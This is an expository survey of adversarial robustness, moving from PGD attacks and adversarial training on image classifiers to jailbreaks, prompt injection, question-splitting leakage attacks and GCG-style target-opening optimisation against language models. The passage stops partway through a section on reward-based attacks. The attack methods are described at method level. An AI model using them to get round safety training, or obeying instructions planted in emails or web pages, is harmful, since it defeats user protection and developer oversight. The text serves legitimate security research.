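# Adversarial robustness of generalist AI models with open-ended outputs

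## Adversarial examples in classifiers and in generalist models

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model behave in a way its developer or user does not want. In the best-known cases, which involve photographs, an attacker alters the pixels of a picture of a horse too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier labels the picture a frog. Researchers have known of such images for more than a decade, and most of the theory concerns classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A generalist model, such as a large language model or a vision-language model, is not trained for any single task. Its outputs are free text, descriptions of images or actions on a computer, so an attacker can aim for almost any content. The methods for attacking generalist models are adapted from those for attacking classifiers, where the mathematics is simplest.

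### Attacking a classifier

Given an input x, a classifier assigns each label a probability and answers with the most probable one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) gives the usual definition of an attack. For an input x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, of size at most ε, such that the most probable label for x + δ is not y. This attack is untargeted, because any wrong label counts as success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, for instance "frog", and succeeds only if the classifier gives that label.

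The number ε is the perturbation budget. Its meaning depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation. The most common measure, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single number in the image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32-pixel photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε to 8/255. A digital image stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker can change each number by up to 8, about 3% of the scale. For example, a red value of 120 can become any whole number from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all the numbers by this much at once. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 such numbers, each with up to 17 permitted values, so one image has up to 17^3072, or roughly 10^3780, permitted versions.

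A budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and wants. What the attacker knows usually depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in each input number would affect the output. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor gradients, and can at most submit inputs and read outputs. They can instead build the attack on a surrogate model, which they can inspect, and the attack may transfer, meaning that the same input also works on the target model. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 64% accuracy against black-box and transfer attacks but only 46% against their strongest white-box attack.

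### Projected gradient descent

That white-box attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which remains the basic tool of the field. It needs a loss function L(θ, x, y), a number that is high when a network with weights θ gives the correct label y a low probability. In ordinary training, the developer adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it:

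xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) ]

The starting point x₀ is the original image plus random noise within the budget. At each step the attacker runs the network on the current image xₜ and computes the gradient ∇ₓL. The gradient has one entry for each number in the image, and the sign of that entry shows whether raising the number would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only these signs and discards the magnitudes. Every number then moves by the step size α in the direction given by its sign. Finally, the projection Π resets any number that is more than ε from its original value to the nearest edge of the permitted range.

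In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) generated attacks for training using ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Suppose a red value is 120 in the original and 123 after the random start, and the gradient entry stays positive. The value rises to 125, 127 and then 129, and the projection returns it to 128. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired label and reverses the sign, so that each step makes that label more probable.

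PGD could in principle get stuck at a poor solution, since the loss has many peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The peaks they found were far apart, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This gave researchers a reason to treat resistance to PGD as evidence of resistance to a wider class of attacks. However, the experiment could not exclude rare, much higher peaks, and later attacks have broken many defences that had looked sound.

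Researchers are less certain why such small changes suffice. Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. Starting from random noise, they used gradient ascent to collect images that an undefended CIFAR-10 network assigned to one class with more than 90% confidence. By a standard measure of effective dimension, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for natural photographs of the same class. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a small change can turn almost any image of a dog into one the network labels a cat. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional regions. The explanation is still a hypothesis, because this result is a correlation and the causal argument rests on a simplified model that treats the regions as ellipsoids.

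### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula. The developer wants weights θ that keep the loss low even after the attacker has chosen the worst permitted perturbation:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here S is the set of permitted perturbations and E is the average over labelled examples (x, y). The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. The outer minimisation is the developer's problem, which adversarial training addresses by training on freshly attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as a regular one.

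The corresponding measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation in S. Computing it exactly is intractable in general (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021, *RobustBench*), so evaluators run attacks and count the inputs on which all of them fail. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on some of the remaining inputs. The public RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks: two variants of PGD with different losses, one attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and one black-box attack. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier ones failed. The leaderboard also lists the results of outside evaluations that find lower robust accuracy.

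The table shows robustness results on three standard tests. CIFAR-100 has small images in 100 classes. ImageNet has higher-resolution images in 1,000 classes, and its usual perturbation budget is half that of CIFAR-100.

| Test and budget | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarially trained, 2017 method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
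| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Highest ranked | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Highest ranked | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Highest under AutoAttack alone | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from the RobustBench leaderboard, where the network of Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first, and the CIFAR-100 figures come from its companion list. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) and may overstate the robustness of the ImageNet network, which uses an add-on called MeanSparse. On CIFAR-10, a network with the same add-on scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

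Bunzel also found that the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so the list lags behind the literature. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported an ImageNet result 11.4 points above the previous ℓ∞ record, achieved by training on far more images. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 for a network with random components. RobustBench excludes such networks because randomness can make an attack fail without making the network much more robust, so this figure is not directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

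Defending a network against adversarial examples also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel compared averaged 12 points lower in accuracy than the best undefended network, and about 7.6 points lower than undefended networks of the same or similar design.

More computing power alone seems unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from a series of training runs that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. In a small study, people also scored around 90% on the attacked images. The remaining errors arose because the attack had altered some pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted, so even a test with only ten labels can lack a clear correct answer near the limit of the allowed perturbation.

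### From labels to generated images

In *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) extended adversarial examples to models that produce content. They attacked variational autoencoders and a related design, the VAE-GAN. Both have an encoder, which compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers called the latent vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds an image from that list. In their scenario, two people save bandwidth by sending each other latent vectors instead of full images. An attacker gives the sender a picture that looks like a kitten. The sender encodes and transmits it, but the receiver's decoder produces a different image chosen by the attacker, such as a request for money.

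Kos and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of two terms, the distance between the original and the altered image and a loss that expressed the attacker's goal. The first term penalised large changes without setting a fixed limit like ε. For the second they tried three versions:

- They trained a classifier on the latent vectors and attacked that classifier, which turned the problem back into the familiar one.
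- They compared the decoder's output with the reconstruction of a target image.
- They compared the latent vector of the altered image with the latent vector of the target, without running the decoder at all.

On handwritten digits, the first version fooled the added classifier every time, but many of the reconstructed images did not show the target digit. An attacker who optimises a stand-in for the goal may satisfy the stand-in without achieving the goal. Matching latent vectors worked better. With photographs of house numbers and zero as the target, about 85 of 100 reconstructions were convincing zeros, compared with about 5 of 100 when the loss compared outputs. Matching latent vectors was also faster, taking 242 seconds per thousand attacks rather than 895. On celebrity faces, however, comparing outputs gave better results.

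Kos and colleagues also tried an untargeted attack, pushing the latent vector as far as possible from its original position, but that distance can grow without limit, and the search normally produced no reasonable adversarial example. Any wrong label is a workable goal for an attack on a classifier, but "any different image" was too vague for this search. Measuring success also took different methods. To score digits automatically, they encoded each reconstruction again and classified the result. Faces have no natural classes, so they compared those reconstructions with the target image by inspection.

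### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The software around the model draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a special token that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can lead to different answers, and an attack may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

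The range of outputs is of another order from a classifier's. A CIFAR-10 network has ten. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible answers exactly 100 tokens long is

100,000^100 = (10^5)^100 = 10^500.

Most of these answers are gibberish, but that hardly helps the defender, because an attacker can set an open-ended target, which is a goal stated in terms of meaning or behaviour, such as "the answer recommends a particular product". If only one answer in 10^400 met that goal, 10^100 answers would still meet it. The defender also often has no single correct answer to use as y in the formulas above.

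Vision-language models add images to the same process. A vision encoder typically cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector for each, and a small network converts these vectors to the format the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the image vectors and text tokens as one sequence. In common designs, every stage from pixel to token probability is differentiable, so a white-box attacker can run PGD on the pixels with a loss defined on the text.

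Many of these models have used the image encoder of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Salvatore and colleagues applied their geometric test to CLIP and found the same weakness as in ordinary classifiers, despite CLIP's broad training on images and captions. The images that CLIP matched closely to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 directions, and a caption of random letters gave an indistinguishable result.

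### Refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection

After its first stage of training, a language model continues text of any kind, including harmful text. To turn it into an assistant, developers typically train it on examples of good responses, including refusals of dangerous requests, and then use reinforcement learning to give higher rewards to responses that human raters or another model prefer. The model becomes very likely to refuse requests that resemble those in training. However, this training does not reliably erase the underlying knowledge, and harmful answers generally keep a small probability. Attackers look for contexts that make those answers much more likely.

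A jailbreak is an input that a user uses to get around the developer's restrictions and make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, that make the model act against the user's wishes. For example, an assistant summarising a mailbox might read a message telling it to forward private correspondence to a stranger. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, demonstrated such attacks on their own test applications and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The attackers only needed to place text where the application would retrieve it, without contacting the user.

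Usage of the term prompt injection varies. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who popularised it, defines it by the mixing of untrusted input with a developer's trusted prompt, which also covers a user who types hostile text into someone else's application. The underlying weakness in both cases is that the model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved document as one sequence of tokens. Training can teach it to give some parts priority, but no hard boundary separates instructions from data.

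Neither jailbreaks nor prompt injections have a natural counterpart to the 8/255 budget. Researchers chose that limit so that the altered picture would keep its true label. A user attempting a jailbreak has no one to hide the prompt from and can write anything. Someone planting an injection may want to hide it from human readers, but can do so with white text on a white page, which does not restrict the wording.

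## Defining a successful attack when there is no correct label

A request to summarise an email has many good answers and no correct label, so researchers cannot measure an attack's success by counting misclassifications. They instead use three conditions, which differ in whether the right output depends on the input.

### Three conditions for success

Let x be the original input, x′ the attacker's version of it and f(x′) the model's output. The set C(x) contains every version of x that the threat model permits the attacker to submit. An attack can then succeed in one of three ways:

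- Wrong answer: x′ is in C(x), and f(x′) is not in A(x), the set of acceptable answers to x.
- Chosen content: x′ is in C(x), and f(x′) is in T, a set of outputs that the attacker picked and that are not acceptable answers to x.
- Forbidden output: f(x′) is in U, a set of outputs that the model should never produce.

Untargeted and targeted attacks on classifiers are special cases. In an untargeted attack, A(x) contains only the correct label, and in a targeted attack, T contains only one label. Each condition applies to a single output because a language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next.

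*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes a test with simple examples of wrong answers and chosen content. The model receives a sum, such as 74 + 98, and a marked passage that it is instructed to ignore. The attacker controls only that passage. For this sum, A(x) contains only 172. In one version, the attacker tries to raise the answer by one, to 173, although 171 or 5,000 would be just as bad for a user who needs the right total. In another, the attacker wants the model to answer 42 whatever the sum, so T contains only 42. A computer can check both results by comparing numbers.

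The set T can be very large when the target is open-ended, but a reader can usually tell whether an answer belongs to it. The set A(x) is a bigger problem because nobody can list every acceptable summary of an email. The wrong-answer condition therefore works best for questions with checkable answers.

Suppose the forbidden outputs form a set U, which contains every text with usable instructions for building an explosive. A user asks for such instructions and the model refuses. The user then presents the request as part of a story, and the model supplies them. The attack has succeeded because the response is in U. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) defines a jailbreak this way, but also requires that the model's response to the plain request is not in U. If x is the plain request and x′ is the reworded one, f(x′) must be in U and f(x) must not be. The second condition ensures that the rewording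 made the difference. Neither condition limits how far x′ may be from x, so the story need not resemble the original request.

### Why some attacks need a limit on the input

If C(x) contained every possible input, the attacker could replace 74 + 98 with 1 + 1. The model would correctly answer 2, but because 2 is not in A(x), this would count as a successful attack. Similarly, an attacker who wanted the model to output 42 could ask for 40 + 2. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, likewise point out that replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack on a classifier. The same output can be right for one input and wrong for another, so the attacker is limited to changes that keep the original answer correct.

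In principle, researchers could drop the limit on perturbation size and compare f(x′) with A(x′), the acceptable answers to the altered input. But someone would then have to work out the right answer to every input an attacker might construct. When perturbations are kept small, researchers can avoid this work by reusing the original photograph's label.

This shortcut is less reliable for text, where one word can change the correct answer. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a search for words that an attacker can add to a claim to change a fact-checking model's verdict. Of the 18 leading words, 8 were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody". Adding one of them cut the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, to 0.014. But the negations also reversed the claims' meaning, so a model that switched from "supported" to "refuted" may well have been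 right. When the search also had to preserve the meaning, effective words were harder to find.

A limit can also apply to where the attacker writes rather than how much. In the arithmetic test, the attacker can write anything inside the marked passage, but the correct answer remains 172 because the sum is outside it. Similarly, in prompt injection the attacker controls an email or a web page but not the user's request, and the request determines which actions are appropriate. If the attacker could rewrite the request, an assistant that forwarded private letters would be following its instructions.

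How strictly to limit changes to the input depends on the attacker's goal. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish five levels, from changes that no person could detect to no restriction. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen because viewers do not mind. Someone hiding a voice assistant command in an advertisement needs a recording that sounds innocent, but can start from any recording. Gilmer and colleagues argued that research on defences had mostly assumed tiny changes without naming a real attacker limited to them. *Position Paper: Beyond Robustness Against Single Attack Types* (2024) adds that no single type of change, such as one bounded in ℓ∞ norm, covers everything an attacker on a classifier might try.

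Forbidden outputs do not need such a limit. Membership in U is what Rando and colleagues call an input-independent property. For example, instructions for making an explosive are unacceptable after any prompt. There is no original answer to preserve, so C(x) can include every possible input.

### Arbitrary prompts and altered weights

Without a limit, the attacker can use role-play, social engineering, strings of gibberish or very long prompts. A perturbation budget describes none of these well. An attacker with a copy of the weights can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it (continuing its training on new examples) or pruning it (removing some of the weights).

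If an attacker could fine-tune a classifier, attacking it would be trivial, because they could train it to mislabel everything. The problem remains meaningful for forbidden outputs, because the attacker wants information from the model and does not care whether its other abilities survive. The condition for success becomes f_θ′(x′) ∈ U, where θ′ is any set of weights the attacker can reach from the originals. Some researchers try to build models that withstand such attacks, on the theory that an attacker cannot extract dangerous knowledge from a model that lacks it. Testing these models is difficult because, as Rando and colleagues point out, an evaluator has to search over the weights, which often outnumber the input dimensions by a factor of a thousand, and has many more settings to get wrong.

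An attacker with no limits can type in a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. If the model complies, its output is in U, but the attacker has learned nothing. Rando and colleagues note that the field has no clear standard for excluding such prompts. The same problem arises when attackers can change the weights, since someone who fine-tunes a model on instructions for an explosive already has the instructions. The forbidden-output condition therefore needs some rule about what the attacker may supply, even though it needs no limit to keep an answer correct.

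### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues include these difficulties in a broader argument, first published in 2025 under the milder title *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They examine six research areas, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Progress had been slow even on small perturbations of images, where the problem was clear. They argue that the problems have become harder in three respects with language models.

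A successful attack is harder to define when there is no correct label, because "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies of jailbreaks searched the output for fixed phrases. Most now use a judge, a second model that classifies the output as harmful or not. This makes the definition circular, since "harmful" then means whatever the judge classifies as harmful. Prompt injection is a partial exception, because an evaluator can check whether the assistant took a specific action, such as sending an email. But that check requires a realistic environment with working tools, which takes a lot of work to build.

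Adversarial problems are harder to solve when outputs are open-ended because the attacker has no natural loss function to optimize. Harmfulness has no mathematical definition, and text changes by whole tokens, so gradients are a less reliable guide than they are for pixels. Rando and colleagues, citing work from 2024, report that human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. The weakness of automated attacks is also a problem for defenders, because adversarial training depends on generating near-worst-case attacks automatically. Developers who cannot generate such attacks train against ones they already know. Nobody can prove a mathematical guarantee of robustness without first specifying which inputs and outputs it covers.

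Evaluation is harder partly because judges make mistakes, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports, and people without expertise struggle to tell whether bomb instructions would work. A defence can score perfectly by refusing every request, so evaluators also have to measure whether the model remains useful across an open-ended range of tasks. Companies often update closed models without announcing it, so if an attack stops working, outsiders cannot tell whether the model has become more robust or the company has added a filter for that attack.

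Under these conditions, researchers may learn little from a higher attack success rate. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025) criticises work that merely raises the rate by, say, 5% on models already known to be vulnerable. It contrasts this work with research on buffer overflows, a classic software flaw. After the first well-known account of how to exploit them, the valuable contributions were new kinds of exploit and new defences, rather than hundreds of variations on the original.

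The claim that the field is making no progress at all is harder to establish. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack in typical cases, but they see barely any improvement in worst-case security. One successful attack is enough to show that a model is not secure, but it does not show how much more effort the attack took than it would have a year earlier. The measurement problems that Rando and colleagues describe make gradual improvement difficult to rule out as well as to demonstrate.

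Rando and colleagues also discuss the reply that real security problems were always this poorly defined, and that the classifier problem looked well defined only because researchers had simplified it, whereas they now study realistic attackers. The criticisms by Gilmer and colleagues support this view. Researchers could define equally artificial problems for language models, for instance by allowing an attacker to add only a prefix of fixed length, but have mostly chosen not to. The reply explains why the new problems are difficult but does not make them easier to measure. Rando and colleagues therefore argue that demonstrating that a deployed system can cause serious harm is valuable even if nobody can define the harm exactly, but that work intended to advance scientific understanding should start with precise problems.

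### Whether "never output X" is a simpler goal

Another reply is that language models have made part of the problem easier. A classifier has to answer "guacamole" for pictures of guacamole but never for pictures of cats, whereas a model that should never explain how to build an explosive can refuse regardless of context. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, which makes it hard to establish that a model will never provide it.

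In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) examined how far an output filter could enforce such a rule. A rule about wording, such as a ban on a list of slurs, is easy to check, but a rule about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for illegal acts, is hard to check because a user can ask the model to encode its answer and decode it afterwards. The rule should forbid the encoded text too, since it conveys the same instructions. But any harmless text could stand for a forbidden one under some reversible code. A filter with access only to the output, and not to the user's code, cannot distinguish harmless text from encoded forbidden text, so it has to permit everything or forbid everything.

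This proof assumes that the model can apply any code a user specifies, including one tailored to a particular output. Real attackers would more likely use general ciphers, which a model may apply incorrectly, and a filter that also reads the prompt might notice the request. The result rules out a guarantee that filters will work, but it does not predict how often they fail in practice.

A second argument in the same work does not depend on codes. Ransomware is a program that encrypts a victim's files so that a criminal can demand payment. Many of its components also have legitimate uses, and a user can ask for each in a separate conversation. If the user knows how to assemble them, the model has helped build ransomware without producing an output in U.

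*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into an automated attack. The attacker uses their own small language model to answer a dangerous question with the help of a larger, protected model. The small model writes several innocent-looking sub-questions and sends them to the protected model. It extracts the relevant facts from each reply, may send more rounds of questions, and then combines the facts into an answer.

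Since no single reply need be forbidden, the usual attack success rate could miss the harm entirely. Glukhov and colleagues instead measured what the attacker learned. They used multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Let p₀ be the probability that the small model gives to the correct option before the attack, and p₁ the probability afterwards. The leaked information is

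p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures the relative increase, and the factor p₁ gives little weight to changes that leave the attacker almost as ignorant as before. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores about 2, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, also ninefold, scores about 0.02. The score is zero when a user asks a model to repeat a text, because the user's knowledge does not change and p₁ equals p₀.

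The baseline was an adapted version of PAIR, a jailbreak method in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt until another answers it. A safety filter checked the prompts and replies in both cases. The table shows the average leakage.

| Attacker's model | Subject | Split questions | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Biology | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | Chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Llama 8B | Biology | 0.59 | 0.28 |
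| Llama 8B | Chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 |

An attacker who starts at 25% on a four-option question would score 0.95 by reaching about 81%, and 0.43 by reaching about 55%. Splitting the questions leaked more in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral on chemistry was not statistically significant. It also triggered the filter less often. The experiment somewhat favoured splitting, because Glukhov and colleagues selected questions that the filter flagged as unsafe, and the jailbreak had to get an answer to the question itself. Choosing the right option in a test is also far easier than making a weapon. Even so, the results show that a model can pass on restricted knowledge through answers that look harmless individually.

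More recent agents have a similar weakness. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave seven agents harmful computer tasks, first whole and then as separate steps with no memory of the earlier conversation. Six of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused about nine in ten of the whole tasks, but at most one in six when the tasks were split into steps.

A developer could limit the leakage by returning the model's answer only with probability t, and an empty reply otherwise. Glukhov and colleagues show that this can bound what an attacker learns, but honest users also get fewer answers. If an empty reply is useless to them, the expected benefit of a question falls to t times its former value. The bound loosens as the attacker asks more questions. Even in the simplest case, a limit of ε per answer permits up to kε over k answers, so protecting against an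 attacker who asks many questions requires a very low t.

The reply about guacamole therefore holds only when X is narrow. A model can refuse to print a particular word without paying much attention to context, but it needs that attention to prevent a user from learning how to make a weapon, because the danger of an answer depends on what the user already knows, what they have asked in other conversations and how they will combine the results. The model has access to less of this context than an image classifier has of the photograph it labels.

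### Simpler objectives and their cost

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, independently reached a similar diagnosis and proposed a remedy. They begin with a general formula for the largest change in output that an attacker can cause:

D(x) = max over x′ ∈ C(x) of d( f(x), f(x′) )

Here d is a distance between outputs, and a smaller D(x) means a more robust model. For a classifier, d is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. Any attack gives a lower bound on D(x), because it shows that a change of that size is possible, and a certificate gives an upper bound. For a language model, C(x) has no obvious boundary and no standard distance captures meaning. A distance based on word overlap, for example, would be small between "take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" but could be large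 between two polite refusals.

Schwinn and colleagues also argue that current tests mix robustness with alignment, meaning whether the developer trained the model to behave in the desired way. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. If the developer never trained a model to avoid this, the model may do it on request, without any attack. Its low score then reflects the developer's choice, but is counted as a lack of robustness in the overall average.

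One proposed remedy is to study smaller problems separately. One test might cover only explicit instructions to use slurs, which a program can detect far more reliably than harm in general. Another might use a model that reveals a secret key only in response to a hidden trigger. In that second test, researchers can measure an attack's progress directly, without a judge, and they know in advance that a successful input exists.

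That last feature would restore a check that researchers lost when they moved from images to text. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always be able to fool a classifier, so if a defence survives such an attack, the test is probably faulty. With language models, even unlimited automated attacks often fail, and evaluators cannot tell whether the defence is strong or the search was poor. With this feature, if an attack fails to extract the key, the search was inadequate, because a trigger is known to exist.

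Schwinn and colleagues also want academic researchers to concentrate on open models, shared code and public leaderboards, rather than on the highest success rate against the newest commercial system. Where commercial systems matter, companies could keep fixed versions available to researchers for a guaranteed period. The history of image classifiers offers some support, since a shared budget and leaderboard made the gains in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 measurable. The same history illustrates the main objection, which Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge, because classifiers that resist small pixel changes may still fail when the colours or weather in the picture change.

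Simplified tests of language models would have similar blind spots. Real attackers face whole systems, including filters and user monitoring, and may exploit the connections between the parts. People have also found weaknesses that automated searches missed. For example, putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models of 2024. Someone who studied only a fixed optimisation problem would have had little reason to try this. Rapid progress in AI could also make results on small models obsolete.

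The hidden key also leaves out the conflict with usefulness. No honest user needs any part of the key, so a developer can block every request for it without making the model less useful. But most people who ask about chemistry or network security have legitimate reasons. An attack that extracts the key demonstrates an effective search method, but a defence that protects the key may not help developers decide which chemistry questions a model should answer.

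## Turning an open-ended goal into a loss function

A gradient-based attack needs a number to improve. If the attacker wants a harmful answer, the natural choice is the probability that the model gives one. Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, express this as a loss to minimise:

L(x′) = −log [ sum over y ∈ Y of P(y | x′) ]

Here x′ is the attacker's prompt, P(y | x′) is the probability that the model responds with y, and Y is the set of all answers that would satisfy the attacker. The loss is zero if the model always gives such an answer. But Y contains far too many answers to list, so nobody can calculate the sum, and attackers minimise a substitute loss.

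### Aiming for an opening of agreement

The most common substitute covers only the first words of the answer. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, chose openings such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. If the opening consists of the tokens t₁ to t_H, the fixed-target loss is

L(x′) = −log P(t₁ … t_H | x′) = −[ log P(t₁ | x′) + log P(t₂ | x′, t₁) + … ]

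The attacker can compute this loss in one run of the model, without generating an answer. Suppose the opening has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it. The whole opening then has a probability of 0.9^20, or about 0.12, and the loss is 2.1. At 0.99 per token, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.2.

Because each token depends on the text so far, a model that has begun to agree to a request will probably continue. Zou and colleagues considered using a complete harmful text as the target, but this would require one particular answer when many others would do, and it would work for only one request. Targeting only the word "Sure" would be too loose, because a prompt that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" more likely. They restated the request in the target to prevent this.

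The loss worked well on Vicuna, an early open chatbot. Zou and colleagues got the model to behave harmfully on 99 of 100 requests and, in a separate test, to produce the exact target text in 88 of 100 cases.

### Low loss without a harmful answer

On newer models, eliciting the target opening often fails to produce a harmful answer. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger et al., 2025) describes an attack on Google's Gemma 1.1 7B that raised the probability of the target opening above 60%, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly, in an almost mocking tone.

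Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happens by attacking four models with 50 harmful requests. They used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method from Zou and colleagues that repeatedly tries single-token changes to a string appended to the request. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was complete, realistic and on topic. The table shows the outcomes as percentages, with the success rate for their own improved openings in the last column.

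| Model | Success | Refusal | Incomplete answer | Off-topic or unrealistic answer | Success with improved opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 | 42.0 |

Gemma 2 rarely refused outright, yet it resisted about as many attacks as Llama 2. Across the models, attacks that reached a lower loss led to fewer refusals but more incomplete and off-topic answers, so the attacks' overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

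A weak search could not explain these failures. Zhu and colleagues also wrote the target opening directly into the model's answer and let the model continue, which is equivalent to a loss of zero. This eliminated refusals but did not significantly raise the success rate.

Other experiments found that loss and success are only loosely related. *Don't Say No* (2024) compared 50 attack strings from the last step of a search and found that the one with the lowest loss was not the most successful. *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) found that attacks with a high loss usually failed, but successful and failed attacks overlapped considerably when the loss was low. The loss can also stay well above zero after an attack has succeeded. According to *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), this makes the average loss over many requests a poor measure of progress, because requests that the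 attack has already solved still add to it.

A fixed opening can also be needlessly hard to elicit. Llama 3 usually begins its answers with "Here" rather than "Sure", and Zhu and colleagues obtained lower losses and more successes by shortening "Sure, here" to "Here". They then chose openings for each model and request, looking for ones that the model would often continue with a complete harmful answer and that were already fairly probable before the attack. When the search could also rewrite the entire prompt, success on Llama 3 rose from 14% to 80%. This suggests that the model's safety training covered familiar openings better than unfamiliar ones.

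### Consistent objectives

Researchers had met the same problem in image classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) call a loss function consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack may fail even if the optimiser finds the best possible value. Tramèr and colleagues broke or weakened 13 published defences and identified the consistency of the loss as an issue in five.

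Suppose prompt A gives the target opening a probability of 60% but leads to a harmful answer only 1% of the time. Prompt B gives the opening a probability of 1% but leads to harmful answers with different wording 40% of the time. The fixed-target loss is 0.5 for A and 4.6 for B, so a perfect optimiser would choose A. An evaluator who tested only A would wrongly conclude that the model was almost unbreakable.

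The error grows if developers train their models against the standard target. A model that has learned to avoid "Sure, here is", or to recover after writing it, will score well on this test but may not resist other ways of eliciting the same content. Zhu and colleagues suspected that developers of newer models had done something like this. More computing power does not correct the error, because a longer search still optimizes for the wrong goal.

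### Maximising the expected reward

Geisler and colleagues replaced the fixed opening with a score for whole answers:

maximise over x′ ∈ C(x): E[ R(y) ], where y is drawn from P(y | x′)

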